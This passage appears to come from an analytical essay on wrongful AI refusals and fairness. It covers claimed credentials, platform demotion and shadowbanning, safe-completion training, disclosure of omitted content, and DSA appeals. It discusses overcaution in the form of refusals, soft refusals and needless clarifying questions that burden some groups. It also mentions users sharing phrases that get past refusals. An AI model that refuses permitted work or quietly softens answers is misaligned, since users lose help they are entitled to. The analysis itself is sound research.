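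The assistant doesn't need to find out whether the user is gay or performs in drag, because a straight playwright might need the same dialogue and a gay user might want it to humiliate an ex-boyfriend. If the user lied about the scene, they get only a page of jokes. When helping by mistake does so little harm, refusal makes sense only if that harm is quite likely.

More context could change the answer. If the user asks to rename one queen after a classmate and turn the lines into text messages, the assistant should decline, because the insults now have a real target. On a homework helper for young children, the assistant should follow the operator's instructions and explain that this service doesn't allow slurs. If the assistant remembers that the user once mentioned being a Baptist, that should not change its answer.

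Suppose the user writes only "give me ten insults for queens" and names the slur. The assistant could ask who is speaking to whom, and where. The user might describe a cabaret act or a plan to heckle a Pride parade, and the assistant would act differently in each case. It would be a mistake to ask whether the user is gay, because anyone can answer yes and an honest user may not want to put the answer in writing.

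The *Model Spec* tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This guidance is mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings, such as a model deleting someone's files after a request to "clean up my desktop". The same approach works for possible refusals, but every question takes the user's time. A question is worth asking only if at least one plausible reply would change what the assistant does; otherwise it is a soft refusal.

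Clarifying questions can also burden people unequally. An assistant might write wedding jokes for straight couples immediately but ask gay couples to explain the purpose of theirs. If it then helped everyone, a count of refusals would show no gap, even though gay couples had to justify themselves every time. In a similar Instagram case, Meta made users responsible for making their intent clear, but the Oversight Board held that they don't need to state it explicitly when the context already makes the use clear. Assistants should follow the Board's approach for requests like the dressing-room scene.

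### A claimed profession and a dangerous request

Now suppose a user claims to be a hospital's security engineer and asks for working code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's patient records system. The story is plausible, since security engineers do test their own systems this way. But unlike the stage scene, the code would be just as useful to a criminal who made the story up.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 such requests (2%) come from people who would cause serious harm, and that the developer refuses when the chance of harm is above 1%. If 30% of the harmless users truthfully say that they are security engineers, the value of that claim depends on how many of the dangerous users say the same thing.

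| Evidence | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Claim, made by 30% of dangerous users | 2,940 | 60 | 2% |
| Claim, made by 60% of dangerous users | 2,940 | 120 | 3.9% |
| Verified job, held by 1% of dangerous users | 2,940 | 2 | 0.07% |

If dangerous users make the claim as often as everyone else, it provides no information. If they have learned that it works and make it twice as often as others, it is a small warning sign. Few dangerous users can pass verification, so passing it brings the risk far below the developer's threshold. A detailed story isn't verification, since a capable criminal may know the jargon better than a nervous new employee.

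A developer could rely on the claim more if dangerous users rarely thought to make it. That might be true for a while, but people share phrases that get past refusals, so the claim would probably lose its value once it became known to work.

Verification also disadvantages people who can't prove they have a qualifying job. In the example, 6,860 harmless requests come from users without a verified job. Once verified users are handled separately, the chance of harm among the remaining requests rises from 2% to 2.8%, which gives the developer even more reason to refuse them. The unverified users might include a student, a freelance researcher, or the only technician at a rural clinic. If the programme accepts mainly employees of large companies in rich countries, it will have a disparate impact even if every check is accurate.

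Developers can reduce this burden by accepting several kinds of evidence. A freelancer might have a public record of reporting flaws responsibly, or a clinic might confirm by email that it authorised a test. Developers should require verification only when the answer could do serious damage. Most questions about security, such as how to recognise a phishing email or why a hospital should update its software, need no proof of employment.

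## Is a partial or softened answer fairer than a refusal?

A partial answer is usually fairer than a refusal if it helps the user and includes a note of what was left out. Without that note, the user may not realise that anything is missing, and anyone counting refusals will record the reply as a success. Platforms had a similar problem when they began to restrict posts instead of deleting them.

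### Limiting a post instead of deleting it

Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, lists what a platform can do short of deleting a post: set an age limit, block the post in some countries, attach a warning or fact-check label, stop the author from earning advertising money (demonetisation), or recommend the post to fewer people. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching.

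A mistaken demotion does less damage than a mistaken deletion, because the post still exists and followers may see it. Mark Zuckerberg also defended demotion by arguing that wherever Facebook sets its rules, people engage more with posts that come close to breaking them, so a stricter ban would only move the problem. Gillespie is not convinced by this theory of what people like.

Later in 2019, YouTube said that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when it recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check this figure, because YouTube decides which videos belong in the category.

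Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, provide better evidence. Each included 100,000 users (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). In the first, Nextdoor hid comments only after someone had reported them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, Perspective scored posts almost as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial detected a change in how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive material they wrote.

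In the second trial, "offensive" meant a high Perspective score, so the 95% includes any friendly insults or posts in African American English (AAE) that Perspective misread. Platforms that hide posts this way typically don't tell the people who wrote them. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook in which people became less likely to repeat an offence after Facebook deleted their comment and notified them. Hiding comments had no significant effect. The notice may explain the difference, but deletion is also a harsher penalty.

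### What creators could prove about YouTube

YouTube's Restricted Mode is an optional filter for schools, libraries and anyone else who wants to avoid mature material. In March 2017, after complaints from LGBTQ creators, the company apologised in *Restricted Mode* (2017) and named videos it had wrongly hidden, including Calum McSwiggan's "Coming Out To Grandma". YouTube's *An update on Restricted Mode* reports that in April the company fixed a fault and made 12 million more videos available, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ+ content. This confirms that the filter wrongly hid videos on a huge scale, but it doesn't establish how unequal the filtering was, because YouTube didn't say what share of LGBTQ videos or other videos it had hidden by mistake.

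The evidence on demonetisation is more mixed. In 2019 the commentary channel Nerd City and two other creators uploaded nearly empty two-second videos titled with 15,296 different terms. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* (2019) reports that YouTube consistently demonetised "gay" but usually allowed advertising on "lesbian", "transgender" and "queer". It always demonetised "Abortion" but never "Abortions". But in longer titles, demonetised videos regained advertising every time the testers replaced "gay" with "happy" or "lesbian" with "friend".

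YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ words that triggered demonetisation and said it checked new classifiers for bias. The denial is compatible with the test results, because early toxicity classifiers also learned to penalise "gay" without any such list. The word swaps are good evidence that identity words affected the results for those titles, but they don't show how often ordinary LGBTQ videos lost money. A real video gives the classifier much more to assess than a title.

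In July 2023, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit that LGBTQ creators had filed against YouTube in 2019. The only remaining claim concerned an implied term of YouTube's contract, and the creators had conceded that YouTube had broad discretion over videos (Goldman, 2023, *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*). In a separate case about race, the judge found that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing intentional discrimination (Bloomberg Law, *Google Beats YouTube Users’ Suit Alleging Racial Discrimination*). Neither ruling decided whether YouTube's software made more mistakes about some groups than others.

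### What creators could prove about TikTok

TikTok once limited people's reach because of who they were. Moderators had to restrict videos by people with disabilities, supposedly to protect them from bullying, according to rules obtained by the German news site Netzpolitik. *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* also describes a list of 24 "special users", many of them fat or openly LGBTQ, whose videos TikTok automatically stopped promoting after a certain number of views. One woman learned from the journalists that she was on the list. TikTok conceded that this was "not the right approach". The rule explicitly singled out disabled people, so it was closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact.

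The best-known complaints by Black creators are harder to settle. In May 2020, TikTok displayed zero views for the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd. In *A message to our Black community*, Pappas and Chikumbu (2020) apologised on TikTok's behalf to Black users who had felt suppressed, but blamed the zero counts on a display fault that affected hashtags generally. They said videos with the two hashtags had received well over 2 billion views.

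Creators also suspected shadowbanning, the secret reduction of a user's reach. Kam Kurosaki, who had more than 80,000 followers, said views of his videos fell from thousands or even hundreds of thousands to barely 1,000 after he posted from Black Lives Matter protests (McCluskey, 2020, *These TikTok Creators Say They’re Still Being Suppressed*). TikTok "unequivocally" denied shadowbanning, and the claim remains unproven. TikTok could have reduced his reach, but followers who had joined for a viral video of his father dancing could also have lost interest.

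A year later, Ziggi Tyler had more definite evidence. Smith (2021) reported in *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat* that TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which connects creators with advertisers, rejected "Black Lives Matter" and "I am a Black man" in his profile but accepted "Pro-white". TikTok admitted to the Daily Dot that its hate-speech filter had been flagging phrases regardless of word order. This confirmed an error in the marketplace but did not confirm that TikTok suppressed Black creators' videos.

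Tyler could film the rejected phrases, just as a YouTube viewer could turn on Restricted Mode and look for a missing video. Kurosaki had only a view count, which is easy to misinterpret. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*) recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one side seemed to be suppressed, and the probability of chance producing such a gap was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But repeated readings of the same video are not independent, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared whole accounts.

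The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts, and its posts about Israel and Palestine were mostly in Arabic. Either difference could affect views per follower without any demotion. Ibrahim and Girmay can't rule out small effects or the demotion of individual posts, and they tested political stance, not race. Their result makes view counts weaker evidence of suppression, but it doesn't refute the Black creators' claims.

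Mayworm, who studied how marginalised users try to prove shadowbanning, told the University of Michigan School of Information that platforms should explain why they suppress certain categories of content instead of denying that they do. Creators could then challenge the decision.

### Training for safe answers

OpenAI trained its older models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a question about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to light". The model might therefore have refused a hobbyist writing in everyday language while giving dangerous details to a user who knew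 the technical style.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead of sorting the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, the model practises, and reward models score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h). The reward is:

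r = h × s

Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A complete but clearly dangerous answer might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A safe general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so training favors it. An answer can score as helpful by doing the task or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation.

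OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing so that the model considers whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model may now outline common car theft methods, for example, but not give detailed instructions. It should still refuse a user who states an intention to hurt someone.

To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed in many other ways. An automated grader scored the models' responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests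 and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often they preferred each model's answer to the paired model's answer, excluding ties.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
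| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are good, but they are weaker evidence about wrongful refusals than they seem. In the controlled comparison, the automated grader's helpfulness scores rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. The grader gave a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so much of the gain on malicious requests may have come from politer and more useful refusals.

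Researchers continued to work on alternatives to the bare refusal in 2026. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for refusing without the refusal statement, which made them more willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the model's decision to refuse but add explanations and constructive alternatives. Partial answers can still be rare, though. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with only 4%. Most refusals gave an ethical reason and typically criticised the request, so a wrongly refused user might well prefer a bare apology.

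### A gap that refusal rates would miss

Yuan and colleagues' main results compare types of request rather than groups of users, so they can't show whether everyone benefits equally. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 harmless requests, and a developer replaces some refusals with vague answers.

| | Refused | Vague answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Group B, before | 60 | 0 | 940 |
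| Group A, after | 10 | 10 | 980 |
| Group B, after | 10 | 50 | 940 |

Replacing some refusals with vague answers cut the refusal rate from 2% to 1% for group A and from 6% to 1% for group B. Group B still gets 40 fewer full answers per 1,000 requests than group A. If a vague answer is worth half a full one, group A's loss per 1,000 requests falls from the equivalent of 20 refusals to 15, and group B's from 60 to 35. The change helps group B, but anyone who checks only refusals will miss the remaining inequality. If a vague answer stops someone from looking elsewhere, it could be even worse than a refusal.

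Safe-completion training could teach a model to give more general answers to prompts in African American English (AAE) if its safety scores were biased. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, for a reward of 0.9, while a general answer gets 0.6. If the reward model wrongly lowered the full answer's safety score to 0.5 when the prompt was in AAE, the general answer would get the higher reward. The reward models take the prompt as input, and Mire and colleagues found that other reward models were less accurate on AAE text. There is no evidence that OpenAI's reward models have this bias.

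Even a more detailed count of replies may miss softened answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorted the answers of 21 models into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. This is better than counting refusals alone, and it showed gaps in how well the models protected different demographic groups. But a full answer and a vague one can both count as safe compliance, so an auditor would also need to compare the quality of the answers each group receives.

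### Saying what is missing

A partial answer can mislead users if the model doesn't disclose what it left out. Suppose a transgender woman asks whether her oestrogen is safe to take with a new medicine. The model might describe the main risk, say that it has left out dosages, and suggest asking a pharmacist for them. If it instead says only that some medicines interact and everyone is different, she could reasonably conclude that nothing more specific is known.

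A partial or softened answer with no notice to the user resembles a shadowban, because the user still sees a reply, just as a shadowbanned creator still sees their post. It can also be harder to spot than Gemma 3's soft refusals, which at least asked the user for more text.

GPT-5's answer to the firework question openly listed the details it would not provide, named safety standards to consult and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. But OpenAI's description of the reward mentions transparency only for refusals, so an answer that did most of a task could apparently score well without indicating that something had been left out. Developers could correct this by lowering the score of any answer that conceals a deliberate omission.

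The main objection to disclosure is that it can help people misuse the system. Platforms shadowban users they expect to evade an open ban, according to *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023). A spammer who learns of a ban can open another account. An assistant that says it has omitted a particular purification step tells a would-be poisoner what to look up. A precise explanation can also help someone reword a request until it gets through.

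This objection is strong when the harm would be severe and naming the missing detail would give the user a clue, but it is weaker when the user has already named the detail. GPT-5 revealed nothing by declining to specify currents, battery types and wire lengths, because the user had asked for them. Even when asked about a dangerous virus, the assistant can say that it has left out technical details for safety without saying which ones. An honest student then knows that the answer is incomplete, and an attacker who wanted a laboratory protocol could already see that the answer didn't include one.

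For most of the requests that assistants wrongly refuse, an assistant has little reason to hide that it softened its answer. If it tones down a protest flyer, it should say so, so the user can put the criticism back.

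## Would a right of appeal correct wrongful refusals?

A right of appeal would correct some wrongful refusals, mainly for people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it. It would do much less for a group that suffers many errors but rarely complains. Appeals suit account suspensions better than single refusals, because a suspension lasts long enough for someone to review it, while a user who wants a poem for a party tonight can't wait weeks for a ruling.

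### How platforms came to offer appeals

In 2018 a group of academics and digital rights organisations published the Santa Clara Principles. The principles called on platforms to publish how many posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user the reason, and offer a timely appeal. Someone who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal, and the user should be able to add information. The principles were voluntary. Their backers published a longer version in 2021.

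The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) wrote similar demands into law. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give them a clear and specific reason when it removes or demotes a post, stops the post from earning money, or suspends an account. The company must identify the law or term of service it relied on and disclose any use of automation. Because the rule covers demotion, a platform that secretly limits an ordinary creator's reach in the EU generally breaks the law.

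Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and forbids platforms to decide these complaints by software alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies. Platforms pay the costs and must engage in good faith, but they don't have to obey the decisions. The system also covers under-protection, since users can challenge a platform for leaving up a post they reported.

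Requiring platforms to give reasons for their decisions doesn't guarantee that the reasons will be good. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU sent 630 million statements of reasons to a public database in the second half of 2025. Earlier research they cite found that most statements gave a breach of the terms of service as the reason without identifying the provision. X reported that it made practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

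A right of appeal can also be ineffective in practice. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users had trouble adding explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. Explanations matter for reclaimed slurs because a second reviewer who sees only the same text will probably make the same mistake. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits Meta with starting to let users add context when they appeal a hate speech removal.

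### How often appeals succeed

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms that had made them, and the platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025. Those services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The total includes online shops such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5%, so it doesn't cover only decisions about speech.

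Very few users go beyond an internal complaint. In the same half-year, users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. Many of these decisions probably involved no judgement of the content, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of how often platforms misjudged it.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows why. The Centre, one of the outside bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up and 52% of decisions to remove one. For hate speech the figures were 70% and 45%, although the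 Centre reviewed only 77 hate speech removals.

Winning an appeal doesn't always change the platform's decision. Eder and colleagues report that at User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, TikTok's final handling of disputed content matched the body's recommendation almost 90% of the time, and Meta's about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success, but these figures don't make it look good.

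The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but the Board issued only 65 decisions in 2024, when it received 558,235 appeals. In 31 of those 65, Meta had reversed its own decision after the Board picked the case and before the Board ruled. Since the Board picks cases that raise difficult or important questions, their reversal rate would be even less typical than a platform's.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

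Users don't appeal a random sample of decisions, so Maynard is wrong to call the internal reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them (5%) by mistake. If authors appeal 20% of the mistaken removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 51% of the appealed removals, about ten times the error rate. If spammers appealed every correct removal of their posts, the reversal rate could fall far below the error rate.

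The platforms' reports contain a better measure, precision, which is the share of items the software flagged that broke the rules. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share flagged wrongly. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures, which can be compared with the reversal rates from Maynard.

| Platform, second half of 2025 | Flags that were wrong | Complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |
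| Snapchat | 6% | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 13.7% | 9.6% |

The platforms rank in opposite order in the two columns. TikTok is the most accurate of the three on the first measure and the least accurate on the second. YouTube's reversal rate may be low partly because it received many baseless complaints; it suspended about 1.5 million users for submitting manifestly unfounded ones.

TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile even with each other. It reported taking 258.69 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. If 2.4% were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes, yet it reversed its decision in about 7.1 million complaints. The complaints may cover other kinds of decision, or complaint reviewers may apply a different standard from the people who measure precision. The companies calculate all these figures themselves, so even the ranking on precision could be wrong.

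Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed less than 0.1% of all content incorrectly. The second figure is much smaller because it divides mistakes by everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing, rather than by enforcement actions. Neither figure shows whether the mistakes fell more heavily on one group.

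### The group that doesn't complain

In the earlier example, an assistant refused 8,910 harmless requests from group A and 2,970 from group B. Suppose people in group A appeal 5% of these refusals and people in group B appeal 1%.

| | Wrongful refusals | Appeals | Share of all wrongful refusals | Share of all appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,910 | 446 | 75% | 94% |
| Group B | 2,970 | 30 | 25% | 6% |

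If every appeal succeeds, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.95% for group A and from 3% to 2.97% for group B. Appeals correct very few of the errors and slightly increase the ratio between the groups, from 3 to about 3.13.

The bigger danger is that the developer will use the appeals to decide what to repair. Its staff would read about 15 justified complaints from group A for every one from group B, and could reasonably conclude that group A has the more urgent problem. Comparing reversal rates wouldn't correct this impression. If group A also filed 446 appeals against correct refusals of harmful requests, and group B filed 30, the reversal rate would be 50% for both groups and the system would look fair.

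The 5% and 1% are invented. A badly treated group might complain more than others because it is angry, but there are also ordinary reasons for a group to complain less. Someone who contests the removal of a reclaimed slur may feel they have to tell a stranger at the company that they are gay. Someone who has lost several appeals may stop trying.

Language is an obvious barrier to appeal, but the evidence on it is not clear-cut. Appeals Centre Europe offers its forms in seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Lithuanian and Slovak are not among them, yet Lithuania and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. But in a small country, one active organisation can file enough disputes to change the ranking.

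The Oversight Board's figures have a similar limit. In 2024, a third of its appeals came from the United States and Canada and 3% came from Sub-Saharan Africa. This may mean that Africans who lose posts rarely appeal, but confirming it would require knowing how many posts Meta wrongly removed in each region, which can't be worked out from appeals.

### Repairing cases and repairing systems

In the best-known criticism of appeals, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the most important decisions come before any post is judged, when a company sets its thresholds, hires its reviewers and chooses which languages its software will cover. Lawyers tend to picture moderation as a series of individual rulings on speech, with appeals to correct the bad ones, but restoring one post doesn't change those earlier decisions. Worse, a company can point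 to its appeals process as proof of fairness.

The platforms' record strongly supports this argument. A Palestinian who appealed a removal in May 2021 could get one post back, but the reviewer would have had no reason to ask why Meta lacked a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. The Oversight Board has been correcting misapplied exceptions for reclaimed slurs since at least 2022 and was still doing so in 2026. When a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals at the end of 2025, Meta fixed the bug, which made far more sense than waiting for each author to appeal.

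Still, an appeal can give people an explanation, which a better threshold can't. A person who has lost an account or a post about their own life is owed one, and telling them that the overall error rate has improved doesn't explain the decision in their case. Eder and colleagues add that a reasoned decision helps a user judge whether going to court is worth the money, including when the decision goes against them.

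Appeals also produce evidence. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases it reviewed involving removals under their rules on restricted goods and services. That is a good reason for platforms to review how they apply those rules, though it is not an error rate. Regulators can use complaints in the same way. According to Slaughter and May, Ireland's media regulator passed dozens of user complaints to the Commission's investigation of Meta, which concerned the design of the appeals tool rather than individual posts.

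A ruling can also change a rule for everyone. Meta used to remove posts that applied "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to a person it had designated as dangerous. The word caused more removals than any other. After the Oversight Board objected, Meta began to allow it in posts with no signs of violence and no praise for the person. The Board then found that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Some of that rise may be due to the war in Lebanon, which escalated between the two periods compared.

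This example supports Douek as much as it supports the defenders of appeals, because the Board changed the rule through a policy advisory opinion, which reviews a whole rule, rather than by ruling on one user's post. The Board's broader advice is harder to enforce. Of its more than 300 recommendations since 2021, the Board could confirm from published information that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47.

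So the two sides are less opposed than they seem. An appeals process mostly helps the people who complain, unless someone reviews the results together and has the power to change the classifier or the rule. Then the process is also useful to the system's designers.

### Contesting a single refusal

Someone who disagrees with an assistant's refusal can rephrase the request and can often press a button to report a bad answer. The report may help the developer, but the user still doesn't have an answer and usually never learns what came of it.

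A proper appeal would need a second decision, and a human reviewer would be too slow to make one for most requests. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is too long for someone planning a protest or doing homework. The reviewer would also have to read a private conversation, and a user who asked about an illness or an affair might prefer to go without the answer.

A second model could review the refusal in seconds. It would work best if it were trained differently from the first and could read the developer's written policy and an explanation from the user. But some of the people who ask for a review will want help with something harmful, and each review gives them another chance to get it.

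Suppose the assistant has made 11,880 wrongful refusals and 10,000 correct ones, and every user asks for a review by a second model, which allows 80% of the harmless requests and 2% of the harmful ones. The review then allows about 9,500 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. It is worthwhile if helping with one harmful request is less than about 48 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Harmful requests for insults or limericks probably fall below that threshold, but those involving dangerous viruses certainly exceed it. Developers could therefore offer a second review for some subjects and not for others.

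They could also run the second review automatically on every refusal in those subjects, so that correction would no longer depend on who complains. In the example with unequal appeal rates, a review on request would correct about 24 of group B's 2,970 wrongful refusals. An automatic review would correct 2,376 if the second model judged both groups equally well. That assumption may well be wrong, because two models trained on similar labels may misread the same dialect.

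### Contesting a suspended account

A suspension is much closer than a refusal to what platforms do. The user loses something they had, such as a work tool or a paid subscription, and the loss lasts until someone reverses it. Anthropic's transparency report for July to December 2025 and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers a later half-year, give figures that show how its appeals have changed.

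| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Some of the successful appeals may also have been against bans from the previous period.

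The number of wrongful bans is unknown. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026 if every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number is probably nearer the low end, because people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this.

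These totals also cover much more than risky requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a ground for a ban, along with repeated violations of its usage policy. A user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The totals aren't broken down by language or country, so outsiders can't check for a gap like the one Facebook's researchers reported in Instagram's account suspensions.

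OpenAI publishes less in one place. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but not for bans or appeals, and it reports complaints from EU users in separate templates. Users can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support service. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation*, the company "may" notify users of its reasons, and may act against people who misuse the complaints process. The warning about misuse is understandable given the junk complaints YouTube receives, but it could also put off an honest user who isn't sure of the rules.

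OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks people to write in English. If they write in another language, the company will use translation software and answer in English. A user whose account was suspended because a classifier misread their Arabic would depend on software to translate the disputed words for the reviewer.

An appeal to an outside body can also fail because the reviewer never sees what led to the decision, as has happened with social media suspensions. Users have sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and it could accept over 5,000 of them. It had reviewed fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026, because platforms usually didn't supply the post that had led to the suspension. Some said they couldn't find it. In its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Oversight Board also raised due process concerns in 2026 about how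 Meta disables accounts. An AI company that wants its suspensions to be reviewable should record which conversation caused each one and let the user decide whether to show it to an outside reviewer.

### Contesting a pattern

Some wrongful refusals can be recognized only by comparing them with other cases. A Thai exile whose request for a protest flyer is refused can't tell whether the assistant refuses all such flyers or only those about Thailand. An association of exiles could find out by collecting members' refusals and sending matched prompts about other governments. It could then file one complaint about any difference it found. The remedy would be a change to the model, which would also help people who never complained.

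A collective complaint also spares individuals from having to identify themselves, and lets someone fluent in the company's language and procedures speak for those who aren't. But it requires an organisation. People who are badly served because of how they write may not think of themselves as a group and are unlikely to have one, so only an audit that doesn't rely on complaints will find them.

The company must also be willing to answer appeals. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, submitted 20 reports through OpenAI's EU reporting form about harmful answers that ChatGPT had given to a fictional 13-year-old. OpenAI responded to only one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. These complaints were about under-protection, and complaints about refusals might fare differently, but a reporting form clearly doesn't guarantee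 a remedy.

### How far EU law reaches

As of December 2026, the DSA gives users no clear right to appeal an assistant's refusal. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it available to the public. Article 17 applies to a wider set of hosting services, but it also concerns restrictions on what users provide. An assistant that declines to write a limerick hasn't removed anything the user posted, so a refusal seems to fall outside all three articles, although no court has settled the question.

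Some parts of an assistant fit the law much better. OpenAI's users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in a public catalogue, and removing one is much like removing a post. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers GPTs, the company's developer forum, its Sora video generator and ChatGPT itself. It says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not say that these include refusals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. The report separately describes the caution that Anthropic trains into its models as a protection that also applies to aspects outside the Act.

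The law will soon impose new duties on OpenAI, but they concern the risks ChatGPT's search function poses to society. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce those risks, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

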